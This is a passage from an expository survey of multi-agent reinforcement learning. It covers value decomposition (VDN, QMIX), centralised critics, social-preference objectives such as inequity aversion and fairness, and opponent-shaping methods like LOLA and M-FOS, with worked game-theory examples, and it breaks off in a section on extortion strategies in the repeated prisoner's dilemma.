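The agents have no individual rewards here. Their individual values are learned only so that the sum predicts the team's return well. After training, each agent takes the action with its own highest value, which also maximises the sum, so the agents no longer need a central controller.

*QMIX* (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018) kept this property but dropped the sum. It feeds the individual values into a second network, the mixing network, which outputs the team value. This network can combine the values in complicated ways that depend on the full state of the game, provided that the team value never falls when an individual value rises (∂Q/∂Qᵢ ≥ 0). *QMIX* enforces this by keeping the network's weights non-negative. Each agent's best action is then still part of the best joint action. The method uses the full state only in training,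 and each agent needs only its own observations when it acts, an arrangement called centralised training with decentralised execution.

A small game shows what the mixing network adds. Agent 1 first chooses which of two games the pair will play. In the first game, the team gets 7 whatever the agents do. The second has these team rewards:

| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: A** | 0 | 1 |
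| **Agent 1: B** | 1 | 8 |

A sum of individual values can't reproduce this table, because agent 1's switch from A to B would have to add the same amount whatever agent 2 does, and here it adds either 1 or 7. If all four cells count equally, the sum with the smallest squared error assigns them −1.5, 2.5, 2.5 and 6.5. When Rashid and colleagues trained VDN with random exploration, it learned nearly the same values (−1.87, 2.31, 2.33 and 6.51). Since 6.51 is less than 7, agent 1 chose the safe game. QMIX learned the correct values and the team got 8.

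Rashid and colleagues also tested the methods on small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent controlled one unit, and all the agents shared a reward for damage and kills. Independent Q-learners never learned to win consistently on any map. VDN did well on some maps, but QMIX did best overall, particularly when the team had different kinds of unit. On one such map, QMIX's close-combat units learned to block the enemy while their teammates fired from a safe distance.

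Even within a team, QMIX can't exactly represent a game in which an agent's best action depends on what a teammate does at the same moment. For example, each of the two drivers on a narrow road should keep left only if the other does too.

### A separate critic for each agent

Value decomposition requires a team reward. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, introduced a method that doesn't, called MADDPG. Each agent has an actor, which is its policy, and a critic, which estimates its return and tells the algorithm how to change the actor. The actor sees only the agent's own observation. The critic sees everyone's observations and actions, but only during training. In the basic version of the method, the algorithm shifts agent i's parameters in the average direction of

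Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) ∇ log πᵢ(aᵢ | oᵢ),

where oᵢ is the agent's own observation and x contains the observations of all the agents. This is the policy gradient formula from earlier with a better-informed Q.

The extra information helps with the changing environment that independent learners face. The critic takes every agent's action as input, and given those actions, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on anyone's policy. The estimates also become less noisy. In a simple coordination problem that Lowe and colleagues analyse, the chance that an ordinary policy gradient estimated from one sample points in the right direction halves with each agent added.

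Each critic learns from its own agent's reward, so the agents' rewards can differ or even conflict. According to *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021), a later method called MAPPO also allows this because it learns a critic for every agent.

MADDPG therefore doesn't require an agent to know what the others are rewarded for, but it does require a lot of other information. Computing a critic's target requires the other agents' next actions, and hence their policies. Lowe and colleagues consider this a mild requirement in simulation, and they offer a version in which each agent learns a model of the others' policies instead. But to fit that model, the agent still needs the others' observations and actions, which two companies whose agents meet in a market would be unlikely to share.

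Better information also doesn't remove the dilemma. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, training with a perfect critic would still make defection more likely. The critic estimates the agent's own return more accurately, but the agent still maximises only that return.

### Adding up rewards that differ

If the agents have different rewards, a designer can add them up to create a team reward. In the prisoner's dilemma, the team then gets 6 if both agents cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Cooperating is better for the team whatever the other agent does, so a value-decomposition method should easily learn to cooperate.

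This works if one designer controls the agents, but it is fragile if they have different owners. After training, an owner could replace its agent's policy with one that always defects and get 5 instead of 3. The owners would also have to disclose their rewards, and an owner that reported rewards ten times their true size would pull the team towards the outcome it prefers. Even honest owners would have to agree on the units for measuring rewards.

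Learning the rewards doesn't by itself solve these problems. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (Mu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) studies teams whose members' roles differ so much that it is hard to write one reward for them all. Its method, MAGPIE, gives each agent its own teacher, which compares two short stretches of play and picks the one it prefers. The algorithm learns a reward function for each agent from these choices. It assumes that the probability of preferring one stretch depends on the difference in return, so that the teacher prefers a stretch whose return is 1 higher about 73% of the time. It then adds the learned rewards together and trains the agents on the total with QMIX.

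In three standard simulated tasks, MAGPIE did about as well as QMIX with the true reward, although it ended slightly lower in one. It also matched QMIX in a simulated phone factory, where three agents set the speed of successive production stages. The teachers were handwritten rules rather than people.

MAGPIE's theory rules out conflicting interests, so these results don't show that it can handle them. Mu and colleagues assume that there is a true team reward and that a teacher prefers a change in its agent's behaviour exactly when the change raises the team's return. They also assume that the other agents always lose less from such a change than the agent making it gains. The prisoner's dilemma violates this last condition. A player who switches to defection gains 2 while a cooperating co-player loses 3, or gains 1 while a defecting co-player loses 4. To keep the rewards consistent, MAGPIE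 penalises a learned reward if the stretch of behaviour that a teacher prefers has the lower estimated total for the team. If the agents' interests really conflicted, this penalty would push the learned reward away from what the teacher wants.

Mu and colleagues prove that their method can reach an equilibrium, but this too is an equilibrium for the team, in which no agent can raise the team's return by changing alone, though one might still be able to raise its own. Their method also depends on the units of the rewards. One theorem guarantees recovery of each reward only up to its scale and an added constant, and the next assumes that the scale is the same for all the agents. If it isn't, the total gives some agents more weight than others for no good reason.

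Research on agents with several objectives has a similar gap. Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) report in *MOMALAND*, a set of benchmarks for this research, that nearly all existing methods assume either a team reward or a known utility function, which defines how an agent weighs its objectives against each other. They know of few methods for individual rewards with unknown utility functions, and the notable example they give works only in games with extra structure, such as symmetry.

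### Objections and a reply

Game theorists and computer scientists had questioned the field's assumptions before deep learning. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2003), Shoham, Powers and Grenager reviewed recent work and found a "fundamental flaw" in that it was unclear what problem the work was meant to solve. They argued in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* (2006) that the field was pursuing several distinct agendas and should separate them.

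Their point matters for cooperation because people use learning agents for different purposes. An engineer building a team of robots can choose the robots' rewards. A firm that sends an agent into a market can't choose the rewards of its competitors' agents. An economist who wants to predict prices in that market needs agents that learn the way real firms do, whether or not firms learn well. A shared reward suits the engineer, but a high team score in StarCraft is little evidence of what would happen in the market. Stone (2007), in *Multiagent learning is not the answer. It is the question*, praised the analysis but replied that, from the perspective of artificial intelligence, multi-agent learning is broader than the game-theoretic framing allows.

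Dafoe and colleagues object to the choice of games. They argue that pure conflict is rare and occurs almost only between two players, because with a third player, some pair could usually gain by working together. Even with two players, the overwhelming majority of the 144 distinct games in which each player has two moves and ranks the four outcomes contain some common interest. Yet in their citation analysis, about 10–15% of the multi-agent citations in machine learning and reinforcement learning papers went to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research. They sorted the papers by keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", which they call a rough proxy.

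They expect and welcome much future work on pure common interest, but argue that mixed-motive research is needed alongside it. Machines will often act for particular people while affecting others, and problems of trust, deception and commitment arise only when interests partly conflict. In one of their examples, a car will make room for another to cross its lane only if the other driver commits to not staying in it. Two cars with a shared reward wouldn't need such a promise. They would also have no reason to deceive each other, so training them together wouldn't teach them to deal with one that deceives them.

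This is a strong argument for studying mixed motives, but research on common interests still contributes to that study. Sunehag and colleagues cite a stateless game with two agents and three actions each that independent Q-learners fail to solve even with a shared reward. Finding the best policies for a team whose members each see only part of the state is intractable in general. Sharing a reward also doesn't solve the problem of working with teammates an agent didn't train with. Agents with different interests need many of the same skills. In Clean Up, for example, agents that have a reason to cooperate still have to divide up the cleaning and the picking.

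Methods developed under these assumptions can also carry over to other settings. Dafoe and colleagues note that counterfactual regret minimisation, an algorithm from poker research, later improved performance in mixed-motive games. MADDPG's separate critics allow agents to have different rewards, at least in simulation.

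## The case for agents that care about others' outcomes

Better training doesn't stop a self-interested agent from defecting in the prisoner's dilemma, so designers who want cooperation can change the agent's objective instead. They add a social preference, a term that depends on how the other agents fare, and then train the agent with an ordinary algorithm.

The idea of agents that care about others' outcomes comes from research on people. *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning* (McKee, Gemp and colleagues, 2020) draws on interdependence theory from social psychology, which holds that people first adjust a game's payoffs to reflect how much they care about the others' outcomes, then choose based on the adjusted payoffs. A game whose stated payoffs create a dilemma may therefore not be a dilemma for the people who play it.

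### Three formulas

The simplest social preference gives an agent a share of its co-player's reward. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the utility of a prosocial agent i with co-player j as

Uᵢ = (1 − α)Rᵢ + αRⱼ.

At α = 0 the agent is selfish, at α = 0.5 it counts both rewards equally, and at α = 1 it ignores its own. Two agents with α = 0.5 have identical objectives, so a team reward is a special case of this formula.

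Social value orientation concerns how rewards divide between an agent and the rest of its group. McKee and colleagues compute the angle

θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward).

The angle is 0° if only the agent receives anything, 45° if it receives as much as the others do on average, and 90° if only the others receive anything. Each agent has a target angle, which is its orientation, and it loses utility when the actual angle differs from the target:

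Uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ_target − θ|.

The weight w determines how much reward the agent will give up to get closer to its target angle. The angle depends only on the proportions of the rewards, so an agent with a target of 90° incurs no penalty when it gets nothing, whether the others get 1 each or 100 each.

Inequity aversion has separate penalties for being behind and for being ahead. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed it in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. For N agents, with weight a on being behind and b on being ahead, it is

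Uᵢ = rᵢ − a/(N − 1) × Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − b/(N − 1) × Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0),

where both sums run over the other agents. The first penalty is a crude model of envy and the second of guilt.

The table applies all three formulas to agents with returns of 9, 6 and 3. In the prosocial column, the average return of the other two agents replaces Rⱼ. The value w = 0.1 per degree is arbitrary, while a = 5 and b = 0.05 gave the strongest results in the experiments with inequity aversion described below.

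| Return | Prosocial (α = 0.5) | Angle θ | Orientation utility (target 45°) | Inequity-averse utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 6.75 | 26.6° | 7.16 | 8.78 |
| 6 | 6.00 | 45.0° | 6.00 | −1.58 |
| 3 | 5.25 | 68.2° | 0.68 | −19.50 |

The third agent, for example, is 6 behind one co-player and 3 behind the other, an average of 4.5, so its penalty is 5 × 4.5 = 22.5. If the first agent's return rose from 9 to 12, the third agent's prosocial utility would rise to 6, because a prosocial agent always gains when others do. Its inequity-averse utility would fall to −27, because an inequity-averse agent that is already behind loses when others gain.

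The two preferences also change the prisoner's dilemma in different ways. With the usual payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0), a prosocial agent with α = 0.5 values mutual cooperation at 3, any outcome where only one player defects at 2.5, and mutual defection at 1. Cooperating is then better whatever the co-player does, as it is for any α above 0.4. An inequity-averse agent with b above 0.4 values exploiting a cooperator at less than 3, so it would rather cooperate with one. This removes greed as a reason to defect, but not fear, because cooperating with a defector is now worth −5a instead of 0, which gives the agent even more reason to defect against one. The game becomes a Stag Hunt, in which mutual defection is still an equilibrium.

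### Being ahead and being behind

Agents in a Markov game receive rewards at different times, so comparing rewards step by step would make an agent seem better off whenever it had just eaten an apple. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* therefore compares running totals of each agent's rewards, in which older rewards gradually fade. Using running totals helps to explain why a weight as small as 0.05 can matter. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2019) let such totals fade by 2.5% a step. At that rate, an apple worth 1 adds 40 to the sum of an agent's running totals over all later steps. An agent that stays ahead of everyone else would eventually incur 0.05 × 40 = 2 in penalties for eating it.

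The 2018 study tested the two aversions separately in groups of five. In Clean Up, aversion to being ahead led two of the five agents to consistently clean large amounts of waste, and the group earned a high collective return. An agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others to eat. Aversion to being behind did not help here. An agent that falls behind can fine the others, but fines do not make cleaning more attractive.

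In Commons Harvest the results were reversed. Aversion to being ahead helped only slightly, which the study attributes to a noisy signal, since the penalty depends on the exact positions of the apples and these change quickly. Aversion to being behind helped much more, even when only one agent in five had it. That agent fined those who took too many apples, and the others learned to take fewer. The group ate more apples over the episode but lost a great deal of reward to fines.

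Delaying the penalties eliminated the benefits of both aversions. Learning algorithms are bad at connecting an action with a distant consequence, and an immediate penalty avoids this problem.

The study also put pairs of agents in separate rooms with a button. Selfish agents never pressed it. Agents averse to being ahead pressed it to send apples to the other room, even when the apples came from their own supply. Agents averse to being behind pressed a button that destroyed the richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing by it. So an aversion that helps police a common resource can also lead an agent to do pointless harm.

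### Mixed populations

In these experiments, the designers chose how many agents in a group had an aversion. McKee and colleagues asked whether a group does better when its members care about others to different degrees. They trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so each agent met many combinations of partners. They used two games, Clean Up and HarvestPatch, a version of Commons Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

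For each game they trained 12 uniform populations, four each at orientations of 0° (selfish), 45° (prosocial) and 90° (altruistic). They also trained 80 mixed populations, where each agent's orientation came from a normal distribution with a mean between 15° and 75° and a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°. The table gives their average collective returns and equality scores, leaving out the two lowest means. Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, so a score of 1 means all agents earn the same.

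| Population | HarvestPatch: return | HarvestPatch: equality | Clean Up: return | Clean Up: equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned high total returns but shared them very unequally. Most of them gave up rewards to support the group, while a few specialised in collecting them. This can happen because an altruist meets its target when it receives nothing and another agent receives something, so in a group made up only of altruists, a few have to miss the target by collecting the rewards.

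Because totals can hide this kind of inequality, McKee and colleagues also compared the median agent's return. In HarvestPatch, it was 27.8 in mixed populations and 15.8 in uniform ones. In Clean Up, it was 14.4 and 4.2, respectively. They conclude that mixed populations produce more "generalized" policies, which do well in many different groups, rather than specialised ones that do the same job whoever the partners are. But the median return is indirect evidence of this. They tested the policies only with partners from the same population of 30 agents.

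The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity either. The best mixed populations had a mean orientation of 75°, and there was no uniform population at 75° to compare them with. At 45°, where both kinds were tested, mixed populations earned a return of 764 in HarvestPatch and uniform ones earned 666, a small difference given the standard deviation of 236 among the mixed populations. In Clean Up, both kinds earned almost nothing at 45°. Among mixed populations with high mean orientations, a wider spread of orientations was associated with slightly higher median returns in HarvestPatch, but the corresponding effect in Clean Up was not statistically significant.

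The evidence that orientation affects behaviour is clearer. McKee and colleagues examined one successful mixed population in each game. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher orientations more often spared the last apple in a patch and kept further from other agents. In Clean Up, they cleaned more and went to the river while they could still see apples to pick.

### Fairness as an objective

The unequal altruists suggest that caring about the total is not enough. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, put altruism and fairness into one formula. For two agents with positive returns it can be written as

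Uᵢ = [(1 − α)Rᵢ^ρ + αRⱼ^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With ρ = 1, this is the prosocial formula, and lower values of ρ penalise inequality. If α = 0.5 and ρ = −1, returns of 9 and 1 give a utility of 1.8, while returns of 5 and 5 give a utility of 5. Wei and colleagues report that agents using this utility achieve higher collective rewards and greater equality in Clean Up and Commons Harvest than selfish or inequity-averse agents.

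In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026), each agent maximises the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others' expected returns. At α = 1, all the agents have the same objective, which ranks outcomes as Nash welfare does when returns are certain. The logarithms give more weight to agents with low expected returns, because the policy gradient divides each agent's Q-value by its expected return from the start of the episode. A gain of 1 therefore counts five times as much for an agent that expects 2 as for one that expects 10.

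In a game where T exceeds R, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches (log T − log R)/(log R − log S). The payoffs must be positive, so the usual prisoner's dilemma needs a constant added to it. Adding 1 gives payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 1 and a threshold of 0.29, while adding 2 gives a threshold of 0.37. The threshold doesn't depend on the units of reward, but it does depend on where zero is, which may be just as arbitrary. Mutual defection can also remain an equilibrium above the threshold. With the first set of payoffs, it remains one until α exceeds 0.63.

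The experiments used Clean Up with seven agents, each with its own network. When all the agents maximised the total return, they ate about 40 apples an episode. Only two agents learned to harvest, and the Gini coefficient was close to 0.8. With the logarithmic objective at α = 1, the group ate about 120 apples and shared them fairly evenly. Of the α values compared, 0.7 did best and 1 did worst, so agents did better when they gave their own returns some extra weight.

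These numbers come from a single game and from short training runs of 300,000 steps, compared with 40 million in the early experiments with Gathering. The agents that maximised the total may not have trained for long enough. With a common reward, agents did well in the *SocialJax* version of Clean Up, although they shared one network. The study also does not prove that its algorithms converge.

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, leave the rewards alone and change the learning step. Their method, FCGrad, has each agent estimate two returns, its own and the group average, and compute a policy gradient for each. It then does the following:

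1. If the two gradients do not conflict (their inner product is zero or positive), the agent follows a weighted average of them.
2. If they conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return.

Suppose the agent's own gradient is (2, 0), the group's is (−1, 1), and the agent earns less than the average. The inner product is −2, so the gradients conflict. Removing the part of the agent's gradient that opposes the group's leaves (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the group's gradient. A small step in this direction raises the agent's return and leaves the group's almost unchanged.

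Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad in three games where some agents had a built-in advantage. In the first, a green agent and a red agent collect coins. An agent gains 1 for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Fifteen in sixteen coins are green. The other two games are Clean Up and Commons Harvest with four agents, some of which start closer to the apples. The table gives Gini coefficients, where lower is more equal.

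| Method | Coins | Clean Up | Commons Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 |
| Group reward only | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 |
| Weighted average of the two gradients | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 |

In Clean Up, agents trained with FCGrad had about the same average return as agents trained on the group reward, and the worst-off agent did better with FCGrad than with any other method. Inequity-averse agents had slightly more equal returns in Commons Harvest, but they earned little. They also failed to learn in Clean Up, where agents with a similar preference had succeeded in 2018, so the benefits of inequity aversion seem to depend on the details of the game and the training.

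In the coin game, the group's total return is highest when each agent collects coins of its own colour. To even out the returns, the green agent has to give up some coins, which lowers the total. Agents that follow different fairness rules might not agree to this.

### Exploitation by selfish strangers

A selfish agent can exploit one that cares about others. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a prosocial agent with α = 0.5 cooperates whatever its co-player does, so a selfish co-player defects and gets 5 in every round while the prosocial agent gets 0. By its own objective, the prosocial agent still does better than it would under mutual defection, because it values each of these rounds at 2.5 and mutual defection at only 1. But the result is bad for an owner who wants the agent to earn rewards for itself. Peysakhovich and Lerer warn of this outcome, and the 2018 inequity-aversion study calls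 its own agents "quite exploitable", since aversion to being ahead produced cooperation only when the whole group had it.

Competition between agents can also eliminate their concern for others' outcomes. Wang and colleagues let social preferences evolve instead of setting them by hand. Each agent had a small reward network that turned all the agents' recent rewards into an extra reward for that agent, and the agents that earned the most passed on their networks. When agents were matched with random partners, the networks tended to become selfish. The groups did no better in Clean Up than agents without reward networks, which earned about 0, and only moderately better in Commons Harvest.

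One reply is to choose partners carefully. When Wang and colleagues ranked agents by how cooperatively they had recently behaved and grouped those of similar rank, the agents earned very high returns. The ranking depended on a reliable measure of cooperation, such as how often an agent had cleaned. Agents that meet as strangers may not have such a measure.

Another response is to retaliate. The single envious agent in Commons Harvest made selfish agents hold back, but this works only if the agent can punish its co-players and they are still learning. A third response is to cooperate only with those who cooperate, as Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend for social dilemmas. Some researchers also randomise agents' social preferences during training, so that agents have to learn whom to help. These responses all make an agent's cooperation depend on its partner's behaviour, which a fixed concern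 for others does not do by itself.

### Control over every agent

Most of these experiments give every agent social preferences. Kim and Sycara's proof that all agents end up with equal returns, for example, assumes that every agent uses their method and that conflicts between the gradients keep recurring. A company with one agent in a market cannot choose the other agents' preferences or methods. It may not even see their rewards, although *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* proposes social preferences that do not depend on other agents' rewards being visible.

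Peysakhovich and Lerer give the most direct reply by proving that in a two-player Stag Hunt, making just one agent sufficiently prosocial leaves mutual cooperation as the only stable outcome of learning. In the Stag Hunt used earlier (R = 3, T = 2, P = 1, S = 0), an agent with α = 0 prefers to cooperate only if it expects its co-player to cooperate with a probability above 50%. Raising α to 0.4 lowers that threshold to 10%. Once α exceeds 0.5, the agent always cooperates, and a selfish co-player that is still learning will learn that cooperating earns it 3 instead of 2. Both agents then get their best outcome, so in this game even a selfish owner has a reason to build an agent that cares about its co-player's outcome.

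In experiments with policy gradient on a simple Stag Hunt, one prosocial agent in a pair helped almost as much as two. In more complex games, one prosocial agent helped less reliably. It helped in a game where two agents had to wait for plants to ripen, but made little difference in a grid version of Stag Hunt, where a lone hunter usually ran into the stag and lost points before the pair had learned to hunt together. In groups of five, a single prosocial agent had a large effect if it was the hub connecting all the others, but little effect if everyone played with everyone. When the payoff depended on the least effort any member put in, even five prosocial agents coordinated poorly.

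The reply also requires the owner to know what kind of game the agent will face. An agent with α just above 0.5 can bring about the best outcome in a stag hunt, but it gets nothing from a selfish co-player in the prisoner's dilemma.

Evolution can find preferences that lead agents to cooperate, but a designer still has to set the conditions for selection. In a second version of their experiment, Wang and colleagues gave all five players in an episode the same reward network and selected these networks by the group's total return. Cooperation then emerged even with random partners, and the groups did as well as those with hand-designed inequity aversion. The evolved preferences differed between the two games, which suggests that a designer would struggle to choose them in advance. Without someone to impose a shared network and group selection, competing owners would more likely keep whichever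 agents earned the most for them. Under that kind of selection, with random partners, the preferences evolved to be selfish.

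## The case for self-interested agents that influence how others learn

A designer can leave every agent selfish but have it take account of its co-player's learning, instead of giving agents social preferences. Each agent then benefits from reciprocating if doing so teaches its co-player to cooperate, an effect that ordinary policy gradient does not account for.

In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its actions or updates for their effect on what a co-player will learn. The co-player doesn't have to be an adversary. The agent is called a shaper, and a co-player that is an independent learner is called a naive learner.

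### LOLA

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the approach with an algorithm called LOLA. Suppose agents 1 and 2 have policies with parameters θ¹ and θ², and expected returns V¹(θ¹, θ²) and V²(θ¹, θ²). Agent 1 derives its update as follows:

1. It predicts that agent 2 will take one step of policy gradient, Δθ² = η ∇₂V², where ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to θ² and η is agent 2's learning rate.
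2. It puts this step into its own return. Instead of V¹(θ¹, θ²), it now maximises V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), which is what it will get once agent 2 has learned.
3. For a small step, this is approximately V¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹.
4. It differentiates with respect to θ¹, remembering that Δθ² depends on θ¹, and obtains the direction

∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V².

An independent learner follows only ∇₁V¹. In the extra term, ∇₂V¹ measures how much agent 1 would gain from a change in agent 2's policy. The second derivatives ∇₁∇₂V² measure how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns.

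Take a game in which cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 3. Player 2 cooperates at rate q, and player 1 mirrors it with weight a, so player 1 cooperates at rate aq. Their returns are

V¹ = 3q − aq and V² = 3aq − q.

Let a and q both be 0.5. The naive gradient on a is −q = −0.5, because mirroring lowers player 1's payoff when q is held fixed. A naive player 1 therefore mirrors less and less. Player 2's gradient on q is 3a − 1, so once a drops below 1/3, player 2 starts to cooperate less too.

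Player 1 gains 3 − a = 2.5 for each unit by which q rises, and each unit of a adds 3 to player 2's gradient on q. The extra term is therefore 2.5 × 3 × η = 7.5η, and the full gradient on a is −0.5 + 7.5η. If η is greater than about 0.067, player 1 learns to reciprocate more. If player 2 learns more slowly than this, player 1 has no incentive to teach it when looking only one step ahead.

Step 4 treats ∇₂V¹ as a constant, although it also depends on θ¹. Without this simplification, the extra term in the example would be 7.0η and the threshold about 0.071. The difference is small here, but *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) restores the missing part and describes it as key to making shaping stable.

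### What LOLA achieved

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each agent got −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. The agents remembered only the previous round. With exact gradients, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 a round over 50 training runs and mostly learned tit-for-tat, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98. LOLA agents that had to estimate the gradients from sampled games averaged −1.17. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) credits LOLA with showing that self-interested agents can reach the best outcome for the group in this game if they have the right learning rule.

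In a separate experiment, Foerster and colleagues paired the two kinds of agent with each other. The table gives the average payoff to the agent in each row:

| | Naive co-player | LOLA co-player |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | −1.99 | −1.54 |
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.04 |

LOLA does better than naive learning whether the other agent is a naive learner or also uses LOLA, so a selfish owner has a reason to switch to it. A naive learner also does better against LOLA than against another naive learner, though it gets less than the LOLA agent.

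LOLA assumes that an agent knows its co-player's policy parameters, learning rule and learning rate, as well as the co-player's rewards, which it needs to calculate the derivatives of V². Foerster and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the parameters from the co-player's observed actions. In a version of the coin game described earlier, LOLA agents picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% with estimated parameters, while naive learners took coins regardless of colour. The agent still needs the co-player's rewards in this version, because it estimates only the parameters.

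LOLA also assumes that the co-player is naive, which is false when two LOLA agents meet. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without having to adapt itself. The consequences are worst in Chicken. In *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022), two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 in a version of the game where a crash gives each driver −100. Each agent kept driving straight because it expected the other to learn to swerve.

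### Longer horizons and simpler updates

Lu and colleagues' own method, M-FOS, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a larger game in which each step is an entire episode of the original game. At each step, the agent observes the policies that both players have just used, or a record of how they played, and chooses its own policy for the next episode. Its reward is its return from that episode. The co-player meanwhile updates its policy by whatever learning rule it uses. In the matrix games, both players start again from new policies after 100 episodes.

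A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can then maximise the total over all 100 episodes. M-FOS doesn't need the co-player's rewards or learning rule, and it can accept losses now for gains many updates later. But it has to train with co-players that start learning from scratch many times. This is easy in simulation, though a company could hardly restart a competitor's agent thousands of times.

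In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues use one network with a long memory instead of separate levels for choosing policies and playing the game. Their method, COALA-PG, also corrects how the agent credits its actions. A naive learner usually updates its policy after a batch of B games played in parallel. An action in one game contributes only about 1/B of that update, but the update then affects all B games. COALA-PG therefore credits an action with 1/B of the rewards from the rest of its own game, plus the rewards from all later games, averaged across the batch. With 100 games in the batch, an action that lowers the current game's reward by 1 counts as a loss of only 0.01.

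Meulemans and colleagues argue that M-FOS gives too much weight to the current episode. When they trained the same network with the M-FOS rule on sampled games of the prisoner's dilemma, the whole group ended up defecting, whereas COALA-PG agents cooperated with each other. COALA-PG doesn't need to know a co-player's parameters or learning rule, or whether the co-player is naive.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, start from two assumptions about the co-player: it learns to maximise its own return, and it chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(βQ), so actions with higher expected returns are more likely. From these they derive a small change to ordinary policy gradient. The change uses each agent's advantage, which is the value of what happened at a step minus the value that the agent expected beforehand. Agent 1 replaces its own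 advantage at time t with

A¹ₜ + βγ (Σ γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ) A²ₜ,

where the sum runs over all earlier steps k. The sum is positive if play has recently gone well for agent 1. In that case, agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat actions that benefit agent 2. If play has gone badly, it becomes less likely to repeat them.

Suppose β = 1 and γ = 0.9, and cooperating now has an advantage of −1 for agent 1 and 3 for agent 2. If agent 1's only earlier advantage came in the previous round and was 1, the adjusted value is −1 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 1.43, so training makes cooperation more likely. If that earlier advantage was −1 instead, the adjusted value is −3.43, so training makes cooperation less likely. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, Duque and colleagues found that agents trained this way learned a policy close to tit-for-tat.

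Duque and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's extra term has a form similar to their own. Their formula avoids second derivatives, so it suits much larger networks, and they report state-of-the-art results in Commons Harvest. But it uses the co-player's advantages, which the algorithm estimates from the co-player's rewards. In a bargaining game where players normally know only their own values for the items, they made all the values public to make the comparison with other methods fair. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) presents a version for larger groups that adds up the shaping terms for all the co-players, so it needs every co-player's advantages.

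| Method | What it needs from the co-player during training | Does it need the co-player's rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters (or an estimate), learning rule and learning rate | Yes |
| M-FOS | Its policies or past play, over many fresh starts | No |
| COALA-PG | Its past play, over many fresh starts | No |
| Advantage Alignment | Its advantages at each step | Yes |

### Extortion

In the example with a and q, player 2 gains by cooperating whenever a is above 1/3. If player 1 mirrors fully (a = 1), player 2 does best by always cooperating, and both get 2. At a = 0.4, player 2 still does best by always cooperating, but player 1 gets 2.6 and player 2 gets 0.2. A patient shaper would therefore prefer extortion, which means reciprocating just enough to keep cooperation the co-player's best reply while taking the larger share of the gains.

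William Press and Freeman Dyson showed in 2012 how far a player can take this in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. As *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains, they proved that a player who remembers only one round can force a linear relationship between the two players' average payoffs. An extortioner can enforce

own payoff − P = χ × (co-player's payoff − P),

where P is the payoff for mutual defection. According to *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*, the extortion factor χ determines how strongly the strategy exploits cooperators, and χ = 1 corresponds to tit-for-tat. Each time the co-player's average payoff rises by 1, the extortioner's rises by χ, as *Friendly-rivalry solution to the iterated n-person public-goods game* puts it.

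With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, one strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with these probabilities:

| Previous round | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 |
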